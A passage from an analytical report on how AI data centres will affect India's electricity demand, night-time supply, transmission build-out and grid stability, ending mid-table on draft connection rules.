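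Outlook Business' *Rising AI, Data Centres to Accelerate Power Demand in India, Says Report* says that India Capital Management, an investment firm, also attributes about a fifth of growth in power demand to AI and data centers, but between 2025 and 2030. This would be over 160 TWh by 2030, more than twice the energy implied by even Wood Mackenzie's capacity forecast, so the estimate seems at least two years too early. The 191 TWh in Fazal's (2026) *India AI Data Centres to Drive 191 TWh Power Demand* would match the ministry's 26.3 GW at a load factor of 83%, which is high for sites that are still filling up.

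National averages also don't show how unevenly the load is spread across states. The Wire reports that Deloitte expects data centers to add 2–3 GW of peak demand in each of the main host states by 2030, or 5–20% of those states' current peaks.

Prasad's second claim, that planners have already dealt with the matter, is harder to accept. Two days earlier, he said that rising demand could require substantially more coal-fired capacity than the CEA had projected, according to IANS's *India's rapid power demand sparks need for additional coal generation* (2026). In March, the IT ministry's secretary told a parliamentary committee that there was no plan yet for meeting even the next few years' increase in demand, ThePrint reported. The government does not track data centers' electricity use centrally, according to KNN India, so planners have little data on when these sites use power.

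### The hours after sunset

Solar panels produce electricity only in daylight, so the usual comparison of yearly supply with yearly demand can't show whether there is enough power at every hour. Grid planners look instead at net load, which is demand minus the output of wind and solar. Coal, hydro, gas, nuclear and storage have to supply the rest.

In the Indian summer, net load usually peaks at around 8 p.m. and is still only about 10% below that peak at 4 a.m., compared with about 30% in California, according to the International Energy Agency's *India's electricity demand grows at night* (2026). Air conditioners are the main cause of this high overnight load. They account for up to a third of consumption on hot nights, even though only about one household in five owns one. Total demand also falls little after dark. On 26 May, it peaked at 265.8 GW during solar hours and 249.9 GW outside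 them, according to Down To Earth's *Power Demand Tracker* (2026).

The IEA calculates that on 21 May, power plants whose output operators can adjust reached 90% of their available capacity, and coal plants reached nearly 92%. That left little spare capacity to cover breakdowns.

New solar farms have reduced India's use of fossil fuel plants in the middle of the day, but those plants now generate more in the evening and overnight. *India's solar power cuts coal use in the day*, by Das, reports the energy think tank Ember's comparison of the first half of 2026 with the same months of 2023. Fossil fuel generation at 1 p.m. fell by 10 GW to about 125 GW, while average generation between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. rose by 22 GW to 168 GW. On the sunniest days, coal plants cannot reduce their output any further without switching off, so grid operators turn down wind and solar farms to keep the coal plants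 running for the evening.

A data center that draws a constant 1 GW would use 24 GWh a day, including 14 GWh between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. At noon it would use solar power that might otherwise go to waste. At night, with India's current power plants, most of the extra electricity needed to supply it would come from coal.

Better air conditioners would limit peak demand more than almost anything a data center could do. The IEA estimates that efficiency standards, building codes and changes in behavior could cut growth in peak demand by as much as a quarter over the medium term. A quarter of the growth expected by FY32 is 29 GW, slightly more than the total projected data center load.

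### Supplying 1 GW around the clock

Suppose a data center needs a constant 1 GW, supplied entirely by new solar farms and batteries. India's solar farms averaged 18.3% of their capacity from July through September, according to Sivalingam, so each gigawatt of panels produced about 4.4 GWh a day.

From 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. the site uses 10 GWh directly from the panels. The batteries must deliver 14 GWh over the other fourteen hours. If they lose 15% of the energy put into them, they need 16.5 GWh of charging. The panels must therefore produce 26.5 GWh a day:

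26.5 GWh ÷ 4.4 GWh per GW ≈ 6 GW of solar

Adding wind reduces the need for storage, because wind farms also produce at night. Indian wind farms averaged 37% of capacity in those months, but this was the windy monsoon season. If they averaged 15% in a calm month, 2 GW of wind farms would supply an average of 0.3 GW, and the site would need about 4.2 GW of solar and 9.8 GWh of storage. In a monsoon like that of 2026, the same equipment would produce over 11 GWh a day more than the site could use, which the owner would have to sell or lose.

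The costs below assume round, illustrative prices of $0.5 billion per GW for solar, $0.9 billion per GW for wind and $125 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for batteries.

| | Solar and batteries | Solar, wind and batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 6 GW | 4.2 GW |
| Wind | None | 2 GW |
| Usable battery storage | 14 GWh | 9.8 GWh |
| Construction cost | $4.8 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Cost of electricity | 6.5 cents per kWh | 7 cents per kWh |

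The last row assumes that financing and upkeep cost 12% of the construction cost each year. At 90 rupees to the dollar, both results are about 6 rupees per kWh. A $25 per kWh change in the battery price changes the solar-only total by only $0.35 billion. The interest rate and the amount of sunshine at the site could matter more.

Five billion dollars is a lot for 1 GW of electricity, but it is only about a third of the $15 billion Google has pledged for its gigawatt-scale hub, so a company that can buy the computers can probably afford the panels and batteries too.

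Bad weather is a more serious obstacle than price. On a cloudy day with half the usual output, the solar-only system would fall about 11 GWh short, nearly half of what the site needs. Its owner could double the number of panels or buy batteries that would sit idle for most of the year. Taking power from the grid on those days would be cheaper, but the grid would then need to keep nearly 1 GW of firm capacity ready for the site, and monsoon clouds often cover several states at once.

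At a 70% load factor, the 26.3 GW of data centers in the national projection would draw 18.4 GW on average. Supplying that with the same mix of solar and batteries would take about 110 GW of solar and 260 GWh of batteries. India has 168 GW of solar and about 9 GWh of batteries today. These figures are a rough guide to the storage that renewable-powered data centers would need. A shared grid would need less, because wind, hydropower and solar in different regions partly offset each other's shortfalls.

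### What India is adding

If night-time demand stays at 94% of the day's peak, as it was on 26 May, it will grow by about 115 GW by FY32, and new supply will have to meet that growth after the sun has set.

**Renewables.** Prasad puts installed renewable capacity at 308 GW and expects about 500 GW by 2030 and 800 GW by FY36, Webindia123 reports. These figures seem to include nuclear power and large dams, because the government's 500 GW target covers all non-fossil capacity and the CEA's plan includes 786 GW of non-fossil capacity for FY36. Reaching 500 GW by the end of 2030 would mean adding about 46 GW a year. Between April 2023 and June 2026, India added 116 GW of renewable capacity, or about 36 GW a year, according to *AI Data Centre Boom to Drive 26.3 GW Power Demand, Renewables Lead*. The pace has picked up since then, so the target is within reach. But solar made up 82% of those additions,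 and more solar alone will not supply power at 8 p.m.

**Storage.** Sivalingam reports that about 9.1 GWh of batteries were operating in the autumn and that developers expected to finish another 3 GWh by December. In the July–September quarter, all storage combined supplied up to 5.5 GW at the night-time peak, up from 4.1 GW the quarter before. The CEA plans for 80 GW of batteries (321 GWh) and 94 GW of pumped storage (567 GWh) by FY36. Pumped storage plants use surplus power to pump water uphill, then let it run back down through turbines later.

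Based on their planned energy and power capacities, the batteries could run at full output for about four hours and the pumped storage for six, so neither would last through a fourteen-hour night at that rate. But operators can use them in turn or at partial output to cover more of the night. The IEA notes that California's batteries meet about a quarter of net load throughout the night.

Storage looks like the part of the plan most likely to fall behind schedule, although Prasad said on 15 October, "Storage is not an issue." He has some support, since government bodies and utilities have already invited bids for about 290 GWh and large batteries typically take only around nine months to build. But those batteries are still far from being in service. Das is less optimistic in *India's battery storage requirement to surge 888-fold by 2035-36*, citing expensive finance, lenders' view of the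 risk and badly designed tenders. (The headline overstates the rise in batteries, because the 888 GWh total includes pumped storage.) India also imports 75–80% of its lithium-ion cells, which make up nearly 80% of a battery system's cost, according to Power Line.

**Coal.** Developers had 44 GW of coal capacity under construction in August, and nearly 40 GW of it was less than half complete. Even if they finish it all by March 2032, coal would meet well under half of the growth in night-time demand. The CEA plans for India to have 84 GW more coal capacity in FY36 than it has now, so companies would have to start building at least another 40 GW, plus replacements for any plants they close. Prasad's remarks on 13 October suggest that the next version of the plan may include even more.

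Gas is unlikely to fill the gap. Turbine manufacturers have a backlog of orders, and the IEA says new gas plants would not come online soon even if India decided to build them.

**Nuclear.** The CEA plans to raise nuclear capacity from 8.8 GW to about 22 GW by FY36. That increase of about 13 GW is half the projected data center load. The government also wants at least five Indian-designed small modular reactors, which are partly factory-built, running by 2033, but they will come too late to supply any of the data center growth projected through FY32. A longer-term goal of 100 GW by 2047 could make nuclear power important for data centers that have not yet been proposed.

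Storage, hydropower and wind therefore have to provide most of the additional power needed after dark. If storage is delayed, operators will have to run coal plants harder or cut supply on the worst nights, even if total generation for the year matches demand.

### Will renewables meet most of the load?

When Naik gave Parliament the 26.3 GW projection in July, he added that the load would be "primarily served by renewable energy capacity". Renewables could supply most of the data centers' electricity over a year but less than half of it on most nights.

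S&P Global supports the yearly version. Das Gupta reports in *India's data centres may become 2nd-biggest power buyer in Apac region* that the company estimated in 2025 that data centers would need another 15–30 GW of renewable capacity, about 10% of planned additions, and that India could manage this easily. But that estimate assumed growth of 44 TWh by 2030. The ministry's projection implies 161 TWh by FY32, nearly four times as much, so the same reasoning would now give 55–110 GW. India could still build that much, but it would be a large share of all new renewable capacity, and other customers need clean electricity too.

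The 2026 figures are less encouraging. Total generation in July–September rose by about 53 TWh from a year earlier, and coal and lignite supplied 39 TWh of the increase, or nearly three-quarters, by Sivalingam's figures. The quarter was not typical, because a poor monsoon had cut hydropower by 20%. But coal generation had also risen 8.4% in April–June, despite 13 GW of new renewable capacity (S&P Global, 2026). Myllyvirta and Aggarwal's headline, *India's power-sector emissions flat for two years due to clean-energy surge*, describes a better trend. Clean energy may well hold emissions down again when demand grows more slowly, but data centers would make slow growth less likely.

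Government planners do not expect coal use to fall quickly. The CEA projects that fossil fuels will supply 66% of India's electricity in FY27 and 51% in FY36. NITI Aayog's *Scenarios Towards Viksit Bharat and Net Zero* (2026), which models the power system to 2070, also projects that coal will support the grid in the near to medium term, especially when the system is under stress.

If the fossil share falls steadily, it will be about 58% in FY32. At that share, the data centers would use 93 TWh of fossil electricity a year and emit around 90 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on coal's rate of roughly a tonne per megawatt-hour. Assuming instead that they run on solar power from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. and on coal for the other 14 hours gives almost the same result, because 14 hours is also 58% of the day.

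The true figure could be much lower if developers pay for new wind farms and batteries, or if most of the projects never open. It could approach 160 million tonnes if the new solar farms would have been built anyway and coal plants meet the extra demand. The IEA expects coal emissions to grow more slowly than coal capacity because some of the new coal plants will run mainly in the evening and at night. Constant demand from data centers would narrow that gap by keeping those plants running for more hours.

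## Can the grid reach the sites in time?

A data center beside a substation with spare capacity can probably get power in about the time the center takes to build. One that needs a new high-voltage substation will probably wait more than four years, at least a year longer than the data center takes to build. Planners could shorten the wait by ordering lines before customers commit to using them, but when they did this for hydrogen plants in Gujarat, the plants did not come. CTUIL also cannot plan lines for about 60 GW of generation projects, partly because no one knows how much electricity data centers will use.

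### Choosing a grid

Suppose a developer plans a campus that will draw up to 500 MW, including cooling. The developer could apply to the discom or the state transmission company to connect through the state grid, as most Indian data centers do. Because the campus exceeds the 50 MW minimum for a "bulk consumer", the developer could instead apply to CTUIL to connect directly to the interstate grid.

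The best guide to timing on the state route is Axis Capital's figure of 18 months for power approval. Building a 220-kilovolt (kV) substation would take about 24 months more if the state company matched the pace planners expect on the interstate grid. Together, the two steps would take about three and a half years, or less if construction started before the last approval arrived.

A direct connection avoids the state's lines, which may be full, but the campus must be within reach of an interstate substation and the developer needs GNA in its own name. Some large customers want both state and interstate connections. Generators and bulk consumers largely supported this "dual connectivity" in comments to CERC, the central electricity regulator, according to Power Peak Digest's *33 GW stuck in Rajasthan and Gujarat renewable zones as CTUIL struggles*. The CEA and Grid Controller of India opposed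 it, saying it would complicate operations and make the network harder to plan efficiently. Dual connectivity would be valuable for a campus built in phases, because the first halls could run on state power while the interstate link was under construction.

A 500 MW connection is large even for the interstate grid. Recent schemes use transformers rated at 500 megavolt-amperes (MVA) to step power down from 400 to 220 kV. The MVA rating covers all the current a transformer carries, including some that does no useful work, so 500 MW of load typically needs about 526 MVA. Two transformers could carry that load, but if one failed, the other would be slightly overloaded, so a site that must keep running needs three.

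### From application to power

The developer applies for GNA through the National Single Window System, a government web portal. CTUIL then models the grid with the new load to check whether the lines and transformers can carry it, even with one of them out of service. It discusses possible schemes at monthly meetings in each region. Power Peak Digest reports that under a draft procedure CTUIL released for comment in late 2025, each meeting's agenda would list the spare capacity at every substation under review.

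Spare capacity at the substation is not always enough, because the lines into the state may be near their limit. In nearly 22 states, General Network Access (GNA) exceeds 70% of the power that the interstate grid can safely deliver, according to an expert quoted in the Central Electricity Authority's *Minutes of the 40th Meeting of National Committee on Transmission (NCT)* (2026). He called these states "extremely vulnerable" if a line or transformer fails.

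Who approves the work depends on its cost. CTUIL awards jobs of up to 1 billion rupees (about $11 million). In March 2026, for example, it ordered two 220 kV bays at Shujalpur in Madhya Pradesh. The bays, which are the switching equipment that connects a line to a substation, will cost about $1.2 million and take 18 months. Bigger schemes go to the NCT. The power ministry issued a formal notice for the Kandla scheme in Gujarat 24 days after the NCT recommended it, and for a scheme at Bikaner in Rajasthan after 32 days.

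Most large schemes then go to auction. A government-owned bid coordinator sets up a company for the project, and firms compete to own it by offering the lowest charge for using the line. At Kandla, the coordinator chose a winner just under six months after the ministry's notice. Other auctions may take longer. In April 2026, the two coordinators were handling 25 schemes, including 13 awaiting bids and five for which they had not yet issued bid documents. The ministry can also assign a scheme directly to Power Grid Corporation.

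At the April meeting, the NCT also set standard construction times for future interstate schemes:

| Work | Months |
|---|---|
| New substation, 400 or 765 kV | 36 |
| New substation, 132 or 220 kV | 24 |
| 765 kV double-circuit line | 30 up to 100 km, 36 beyond |
| 400 kV double-circuit line | 24 up to 50 km, 30 beyond |
| 132 or 220 kV line | 24 |
| Extension of an existing substation | 24–30 |
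| High-voltage direct current (HVDC) link | 48–54 |
| Extra time for cities, industrial areas and difficult terrain | 6–12 |

When a scheme combines several of these, its deadline is that of the slowest. The times run until the equipment is in service, so they include energizing, when engineers test the protection systems, meters and data links before switching on the connection.

The next table adds up the time for each step for the 500 MW campus. The six months for application and study are an assumption, and the approval and bidding times come from the Kandla and Bikaner schemes.

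| Step | Extending an existing substation | New 400 kV substation | New 400 kV substation in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and study | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Approval | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Bidding | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Construction and energizing | 18–30 months | 36 months | 42–48 months |
| **Total** | **25–37 months** | **49 months** | **55–61 months** |

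Axis estimated that a data center takes 28 to 36 months to build, so a site that can use an existing substation should get power at about the time it opens. At a site that needs a new substation, the developer would have to apply for a grid connection 13 to 21 months before awarding the building contract, when it may not have a customer yet.

The same lead times limit how much of the power ministry's projected 26.3 GW can be connected by March 2032. Assuming no delays, a site that needs a new 400 kV substation would have to apply by February 2028 to be running by then, and a site in a city might have to apply a year earlier.

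### Why lines run late

Interstate lines often run late. In a December 2025 review that excluded projects more than two years behind schedule, CTUIL found that 56 of 63 delayed projects would have met their deadlines with another 12 to 18 months. A delay of that length would extend the 49 months in the table to 61–67 months.

The NCT's standard times are meant to be more realistic, but a comparable 2024 scheme at Mundra in Gujarat already had 36 months. The new standard may therefore allow little extra time, at least for large substations.

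CTUIL attributes the delays mainly to forest clearances, land for substations and rights of way (permission to run a line across someone else's land). A long line crosses many properties, and a dispute over any one can hold up the whole line. Khetri–Narela, a 765 kV line that carries Rajasthan's renewable power toward Delhi, was due in November 2023. Its owner revised the date several times and put the line into service in December 2025, according to Power Peak Digest.

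A transmission scheme near Pune, a large city southeast of Mumbai, ran into two problems before construction started. In 2026 the state transmission company told planners that its Lonikand substation had no space for the two bays a new line needed. Another line in the scheme would have passed too close to a radio telescope, whose operators require high-voltage lines to stay at least 15 km from its antennas. The detour lengthened that line from 100 to 145 km, although the line into Lonikand became 48 km shorter, according to the Central Electricity Authority's minutes of the July meeting of the National Committee on Transmission.

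A finished line can also stand idle because different companies often win the contracts for the line, the substation it runs to and the bays that join them, and one of them may finish late. In November 2026, private transmission firms asked the power ministry to pay them in full for finished assets that another company's delay keeps out of service, according to The Hitavada's *Power transmission developers seek relief for projects hit by interconnection delays* (2026). Full payment would protect the firms' income, but a data center at the end of the line would still have no power.

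### What the access records miss

CTUIL's monthly lists record who has obtained GNA, how much and from what date. For a data center connecting directly to the interstate grid, being listed is better evidence of progress than an investment announcement. But most sites rely on their discom's GNA, and the lists do not show them. A state could add hundreds of megawatts of data centers before it needed to file an application for more access that would appear in CTUIL's records.

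Power Peak Digest reports that CTUIL says it cannot plan new lines partly because states have not sought more GNA. The states may doubt that the data centers will arrive soon, or they may be leaving their applications late, which would be risky because substations take a long time to build.

GNA can also be hard to transfer when a site changes hands. Tata Steel sold a plant's load to another metals company and asked CTUIL to transfer 68 MW of GNA-RE with it, but the rules had no provision for this. CERC proposed one in May 2026. It would also benefit data center investors, since without it the buyer of a half-built campus might have to apply for GNA again.

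### Building ahead of demand

If grid planners wait for firm applications before ordering lines, a finished data center may go without enough power for a year or more. But if they order lines based on announcements, the lines may go unused, and other electricity users will have to pay for them.

The second risk became real at Kandla, a port in Gujarat where companies were expected to make hydrogen and ammonia with renewable electricity. On 6 August 2024, the NCT recommended a transmission scheme to supply 3 GW of this load. The power ministry appointed a bid coordinator on 30 August, and the coordinator issued a letter of intent to the winning bidder on 19 February 2025. But the coordinator did not hand over the project company, and the bidder eventually declined to keep its offer open.

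Gujarat's transmission plans assumed that hydrogen and ammonia plants would need 9.25 GW by 2031, but by the end of 2025 CTUIL had received only one application, from the engineering company L&T for 0.575 GW at Kandla (Power Peak Digest's *NCT backs transmission schemes for 25.5 GW renewable evacuation in Gujarat* (2026)). By July 2026 companies had withdrawn all the earlier applications in the area.

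That month the NCT recommended that the ministry cancel the scheme, almost two years after first backing it. Officials from the renewable energy ministry said companies were again considering projects, and CTUIL had received a new application for 500 MW on 4 July. The committee's chairperson suggested connecting any new projects to existing interstate substations nearby, at a voltage suited to their size. CTUIL will plan a larger scheme only if firm demand appears.

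The NCT caught the problem before anyone built the line. A similar 3 GW scheme at Mundra, also in Gujarat, got slightly further. The NCT set it aside in April 2026 because no one had applied to use it, but by then the winning bidder had already applied to CERC for a license.

Dropping the lines solves only part of the problem, because planners had also counted on the hydrogen plants to use power from solar and wind farms in the same state. S. R. Narasimhan, an expert member of the NCT, warned that without those plants the lines out of Khavda, a huge renewable energy park near the Pakistani border, would be more congested. Similarly, if planners assume several gigawatts of data center demand at one site and the developers go elsewhere, nearby generators could lose their market.

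Building a transmission line early would pay off if the chance of the data centers being built was more than about 15%, assuming that ordering early saves one year of delay and that the line's whole cost is wasted if no data centers are built. This estimate uses the Mundra scheme, which would have cost 28 billion rupees, or about $310 million, for 3 GW. Building 3 GW of data centers, excluding the computers, would cost about $18 billion at CareEdge's rate. At an annual financing cost of 10%, leaving those buildings without power for a year would cost $1.8 billion, nearly six times the price of the line.

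This calculation probably overstates the case for early construction, because a big load may need reinforcements far beyond its own substation and a developer who expects a delay can postpone the building. But tripling the cost of the grid works would raise the threshold only to about 34%. Data centers are also less risky than the hydrogen plants were, because many already have long-term customers.

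The harder problem is that a late line hurts the data center's owner, while the cost of an unused one can fall on everyone who uses the interstate grid. In a document published by CERC, CTUIL says the cost of connecting a bulk consumer may go into the common pool of transmission charges. Planners could order lines earlier with less risk to the public if developers had to post a large deposit and forfeit it when they failed to build.

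### Power plants waiting for lines

Uncertainty about demand is also delaying grid connections for generators. A generator that wants to use the interstate grid first gets "in-principle" connectivity, then a final grant after CTUIL has identified the lines it needs. CTUIL says it cannot identify those lines for about 60 GW of projects, some 33 GW of which are in renewable energy zones in Rajasthan and Gujarat.

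CTUIL's explanation, in a CERC memorandum summarized by Power Peak Digest, is that India already has surplus power in solar hours and demand is not growing enough to absorb more. CTUIL also cites uncertainty about hydrogen, ammonia and data centers, and the minimum output of coal plants. A line from a new solar farm has little value if every region it could serve already has surplus solar power at noon.

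Data centers could in principle use much of this power, since they would need about 110 GW of solar panels for round-the-clock supply, nearly twice the backlog. But CTUIL can't design a line without knowing where it should end, and it can't know that while a developer is still choosing between Mumbai and Visakhapatnam.

A dispute over 6 GW of projects at Bikaner shows how difficult these choices are. In March 2026 the NCT considered dropping a planned substation, Bikaner-V, and having the developers add batteries and use four other substations in the area after dark, when lines built for solar power have room. None of the developers agreed to move.

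Narasimhan favored batteries, which he thought would cost less than the new lines and enter service sooner. But the rules for night-time access require only two hours of storage. He thought this would do little to reduce the need for lines and that at least five hours would be necessary. Evening power from such a system would cost 6.5–7 rupees per kWh, and he expected buyers to be hard to find. Data centers might be among the few customers willing to pay that much.

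The renewable energy ministry argued for the substation because developers had already acquired about 15,000 acres, relying on their in-principle grants. Buyers also increasingly wanted power day and night, which requires a line available at all hours. The NCT recommended the substation in May, and the power ministry gave formal notice of it on 19 June.

Even generators connected to the grid may be unable to deliver their power. Narasimhan told the committee that 11 GW of renewable plants, 6.5 GW in Gujarat and 4.5 GW in Rajasthan, were losing 90–95% of their output in April 2026 because the lines planned for them were late. If all of these plants were solar and the restrictions lasted a year, the lost output would be about 16 TWh, nearly twice what India's data centers use. But most of it would be generated during the day, so it would not relieve the shortages after sunset.

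CERC tried to deal with the backlog by changing its connection rules. At a meeting on 29 April, CTUIL asked for the power to close applications when it could not identify a suitable line. CERC issued a draft amendment on 20 May. In *CERC proposes Fourth Amendment to GNA Regulations*, the law firm Saraf & Partners listed a right for developers to withdraw when a connection was badly delayed among the draft's most significant proposals.

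The final version, dated 11 November, still lets developers withdraw. A developer that has waited two years without a final grant has 45 days to give up its connectivity. One whose final grant took two years or more has 45 days after receiving it. In both cases, the developer must give up all of its connectivity and lose its application fee, according to Headwaters Wire's *Indian regulator issues fourth amendment to grid connectivity regulations* (2026). The outlet's summary mentions no power for CTUIL to close applications on its own initiative.

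The backlog will therefore shrink only as fast as developers choose to leave, unless demand grows or CTUIL finds new routes. Many may stay, since holding a place costs little compared with the land they have already bought. The amendment does make better use of existing lines by letting renewable and storage projects of at least 50 MW seek access outside solar hours at other substations, provided the grid has room without new construction. CTUIL has until about 10 January 2027 to issue a revised procedure.

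Developers that hold grid connectivity but fail to build are a separate problem, because they occupy capacity that others could use. Between 2022 and December 2025, CTUIL revoked connectivity for 6.3 GW of renewable projects from 24 developers because of delays on the developers' side (Rediff Money's *CTUIL Revokes Grid Access for 6.3 GW RE Projects* (2025)). CERC has since softened this policy by letting late producers pay for more time instead of automatically losing their place (Business Standard's *CERC allows renewable producers to pay for extended grid connectivity* (2026)). This will save some good projects, but it will also keep some line capacity idle for longer.

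### How much of the spending serves data centers

India's national transmission plan calls for spending 9.16 trillion rupees (about $102 billion) by FY32, about half the government's AI investment target. The plan dates from October 2024, four months before the power ministry first projected data center demand. Much of the money is for connecting renewable power. Green Energy Corridor III, which the government approved on 30 September 2026, is also mainly for renewables, but it pays for lines within states.

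The NCT's decisions in 2026 follow the same pattern. Early in the year it recommended 240 billion rupees ($2.7 billion) of schemes to carry renewable power out of Gujarat. Power Peak Digest gives their capacity as 25.5 GW, but the individual schemes add up to 14 GW. The committee put off the lines for Khavda until it could see more demand. Fewer works are for large loads, and they include a network expansion to supply about 3.6 GW around Jamnagar, in Gujarat, and stronger wires on existing lines around Kolkata. Andhra Pradesh is planning its own network for the data centers at Visakhapatnam.

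Lines built for renewables can still help data centers if they end near the cities where the data centers are. The most useful for Mumbai may be a 6 GW HVDC link from Barmer, in Rajasthan's desert, to Murbad, northeast of the city. In April 2026 the government had still not awarded the contract. Construction takes 48–54 months, so the link could not have opened before April 2030 even if the government had awarded the contract that month. Some planning studies already assume that the link exists.

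Power arriving at Murbad would still have to cross the local network. The 400 kV lines from Padghe, another substation outside Mumbai, to Navi Mumbai and Kharghar serve the country's largest cluster of data centers. Planners expect these lines may become heavily loaded within two years and have proposed fitting them with sensors that measure how much current they can safely carry as the weather changes. On a cool or windy day, operators could then send more power through them without new towers or rights of way. Power Grid has tried this on a 95 km line in Tamil Nadu, but that line never carried enough power to need the extra capacity.

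## Could data centers of this size destabilize the grid?

A sudden loss of 1 GW of data centers would probably not endanger India's national grid, which has withstood losses of generation several times as large. However, it could raise the voltage around a single city or campus enough to disconnect other customers and generators. Such a loss can happen when protection systems respond to a brief fault by switching many data centers to backup power at once. AI training can also make a campus's power draw swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. The CEA drafted rules in July 2026 that deal with sudden losses better than with these swings, and they would apply only to customers of 50 MW or more.

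### How a brief fault disconnects a whole cluster

When a power line short-circuits, the voltage dips across the surrounding network until circuit breakers isolate the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Computers tolerate these dips poorly, so a data center has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). The UPS switches to batteries in a fraction of one cycle of the current and signals the generators to start, as an engineer who designs these systems explains in POWER.

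After a single dip, the UPS normally goes back to grid power. But breakers often reconnect a line automatically to test whether the fault has cleared, and each failed attempt causes another dip. Some data centers count the dips, and after the third they switch to their generators and stay on them. Bauer (2025) calls this logic "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a presentation for the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

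On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. About 60 of them disconnected, according to *Powering India's Mega AI Campuses* (Pillai, 2026), a presentation by the president of the India Smart Grid Forum, a public-private think tank. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, and NERC's *Incident Review* found that all of it came from data centers.

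Losing that much load raises the grid's frequency, because power stations are then generating more power than customers are using. It also raises the voltage, because less power is flowing through the lines. Planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of large loads, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*.

A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of the grid operator, PJM, and the local utility, Dominion. A conductor pulled loose on another 230 kV line, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Breakers cleared the fault within two or three cycles (about 0.05 seconds), then reconnected the line and tripped again.

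Data centers drawing 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect about a minute later. PJM puts the total lower, at about 3,800 MW. Frequency, normally 60 hertz, peaked at 60.092. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the data centers reconnected within half an hour.

The grid's own protection had worked correctly. PJM quoted Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, as saying, "These data centers are too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like."

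American regulators took about two years after the first event to move toward binding rules. In July 2026, Texas approved "ride-through" rules, which require data centers to stay connected during a disturbance (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). The first sites to follow the Texas standard were about to open in November, according to Cooper (2026, *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*), who runs a battery company that stands to gain from such rules.

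NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in the same month (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Utility Dive reports that NERC does not expect to set minimum ride-through requirements until 2027.

### Why AI training makes demand swing

During AI training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then slow down together while they exchange results, so the whole campus's power demand can rise and fall with them. Pillai gives the example of a site whose demand drops from 500 MW to 100 MW in seconds to minutes, and cites studies in which swings of up to 1 GW happen several times a minute.

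He also says that present grids cannot handle swings of more than 20% within seconds. That seems too simple as a general limit, because the effect depends on how many megawatts change and how strong the nearby network is. A 400 MW swing is only 0.15% of India's record demand, but at a weak substation it could make the voltage flicker for every other customer. Repeated swings can also cause oscillations between distant groups of generators if the swings occur at one of the grid's natural frequencies.

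Samir Chandra Saxena, who heads Grid Controller of India, warned in February that "highly spiky" data center loads could threaten grid stability, Energetica India reported. A site that mostly answers users' requests should draw steadier power than one that trains AI models, because its millions of small jobs start and finish at different times. The risk therefore depends on how much of India's data center capacity companies use for training, which few have disclosed.

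### How large is a 1 GW trip?

India's grid is synchronized, so generators across the country turn in step at 50 hertz and share any imbalance between supply and demand. The table compares a 1 GW trip with the 2026 event in Virginia. The 15 GW state is an illustrative example.

| Sudden loss of load | Network | Demand beforehand | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | India at its record peak | 270.8 GW | 0.4% |
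| 1 GW | A state drawing 15 GW | 15 GW | 7% |
| 3.8 GW | PJM, July 2026 | 100 GW | 4% |
| 3.9 GW | Dominion's zone, July 2026 | 17.4 GW | 22% |

India's grid has already had larger shocks in the opposite direction, from sudden losses of generation. Das's *India sees 68 major renewable sector grid disturbances* reports 68 major disturbances at the country's renewable energy complexes between January 2022 and June 2025, with generation losses of up to 7 GW. Most involved solar and wind plants in Rajasthan and Gujarat that failed to meet ride-through rules.

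The risk looks greater locally. In some host states, the data center growth Deloitte expects by 2030 could reach 20% of current peak demand, close to the share Dominion's zone lost in 2026. Nearby solar farms might also disconnect when the voltage jumps, as the second group of Virginia data centers did.

Very large clusters could turn the local problem into a national one. Virginia lost load equal to about 60% of the combined maximum load of its two main data center areas. If developers built the nearly 15 GW proposed around Visakhapatnam and the same share disconnected, India would lose about 9 GW of load, more than the loss in any of the renewable disturbances. This assumes that every site is operating near full capacity.

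Reconnecting data centers to the grid is also a risk in India. If 1 GW of demand returned within a few minutes at 9 p.m. on a hot night, power stations already near their limits would have to supply it. Grid operators would need the authority to tell data centers when to reconnect and how quickly.

### The CEA's warning to the states

In its National Generation Adequacy Plan, released in March 2026, the CEA urged Maharashtra, Andhra Pradesh, Telangana and Tamil Nadu to forecast data center demand, plan enough generation for it and strengthen their transmission and distribution networks, according to ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts*. Outlook Business reported that the CEA was also preparing to include data centers in the formal supply plans of states and distribution companies.

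The March plan puts data center demand at more than 13.6 GW by 2032, according to ThePrint, which has a copy. The CEA's national demand forecast is therefore more likely to include that much.

Jitesh Patil, who heads one of Telangana's state-owned electricity distribution companies, said a surge could reach half a gigawatt and "destabilise the grid" if the lines were inadequate. Pridhvitej Immadi, his counterpart in eastern Andhra Pradesh, said the Central Electricity Authority had asked his company to plan for surges and a possible outage. Murali Krishna Gannamani, whose company works on infrastructure for Google's Visakhapatnam project, was more confident and pointed to dedicated power lines.

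But the CEA's request mainly concerns having enough electricity and the lines to carry it. A state could meet it and still have a cluster of data centers disconnect during a voltage dip, as happened in Virginia despite ample supply.

The CEA's draft transmission planning criteria have the same limitation. They would class data centers as "critical loads", alongside hospitals and airports, with full redundancy and two separate supply sources where feasible (Power Peak Digest's *CEA proposes major updates to transmission planning norms*). Two sources protect a site when one line fails, but they may not prevent a transfer to backup power, because the same voltage dip can reach both.

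### What the draft connection rules require

The CEA's draft Technical Standards for Connectivity to the Grid would replace standards from 2007 and apply to anyone connecting at 33 kV or above. Customers with loads of at least 50 MW that connect through inverters or similar electronics would have to stay connected during specified voltage and frequency disturbances, according to Power Line's *Getting Future Ready* (2026). Large data centers should fall into this group because their UPS systems use such electronics.

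| Issue | What the draft requires |
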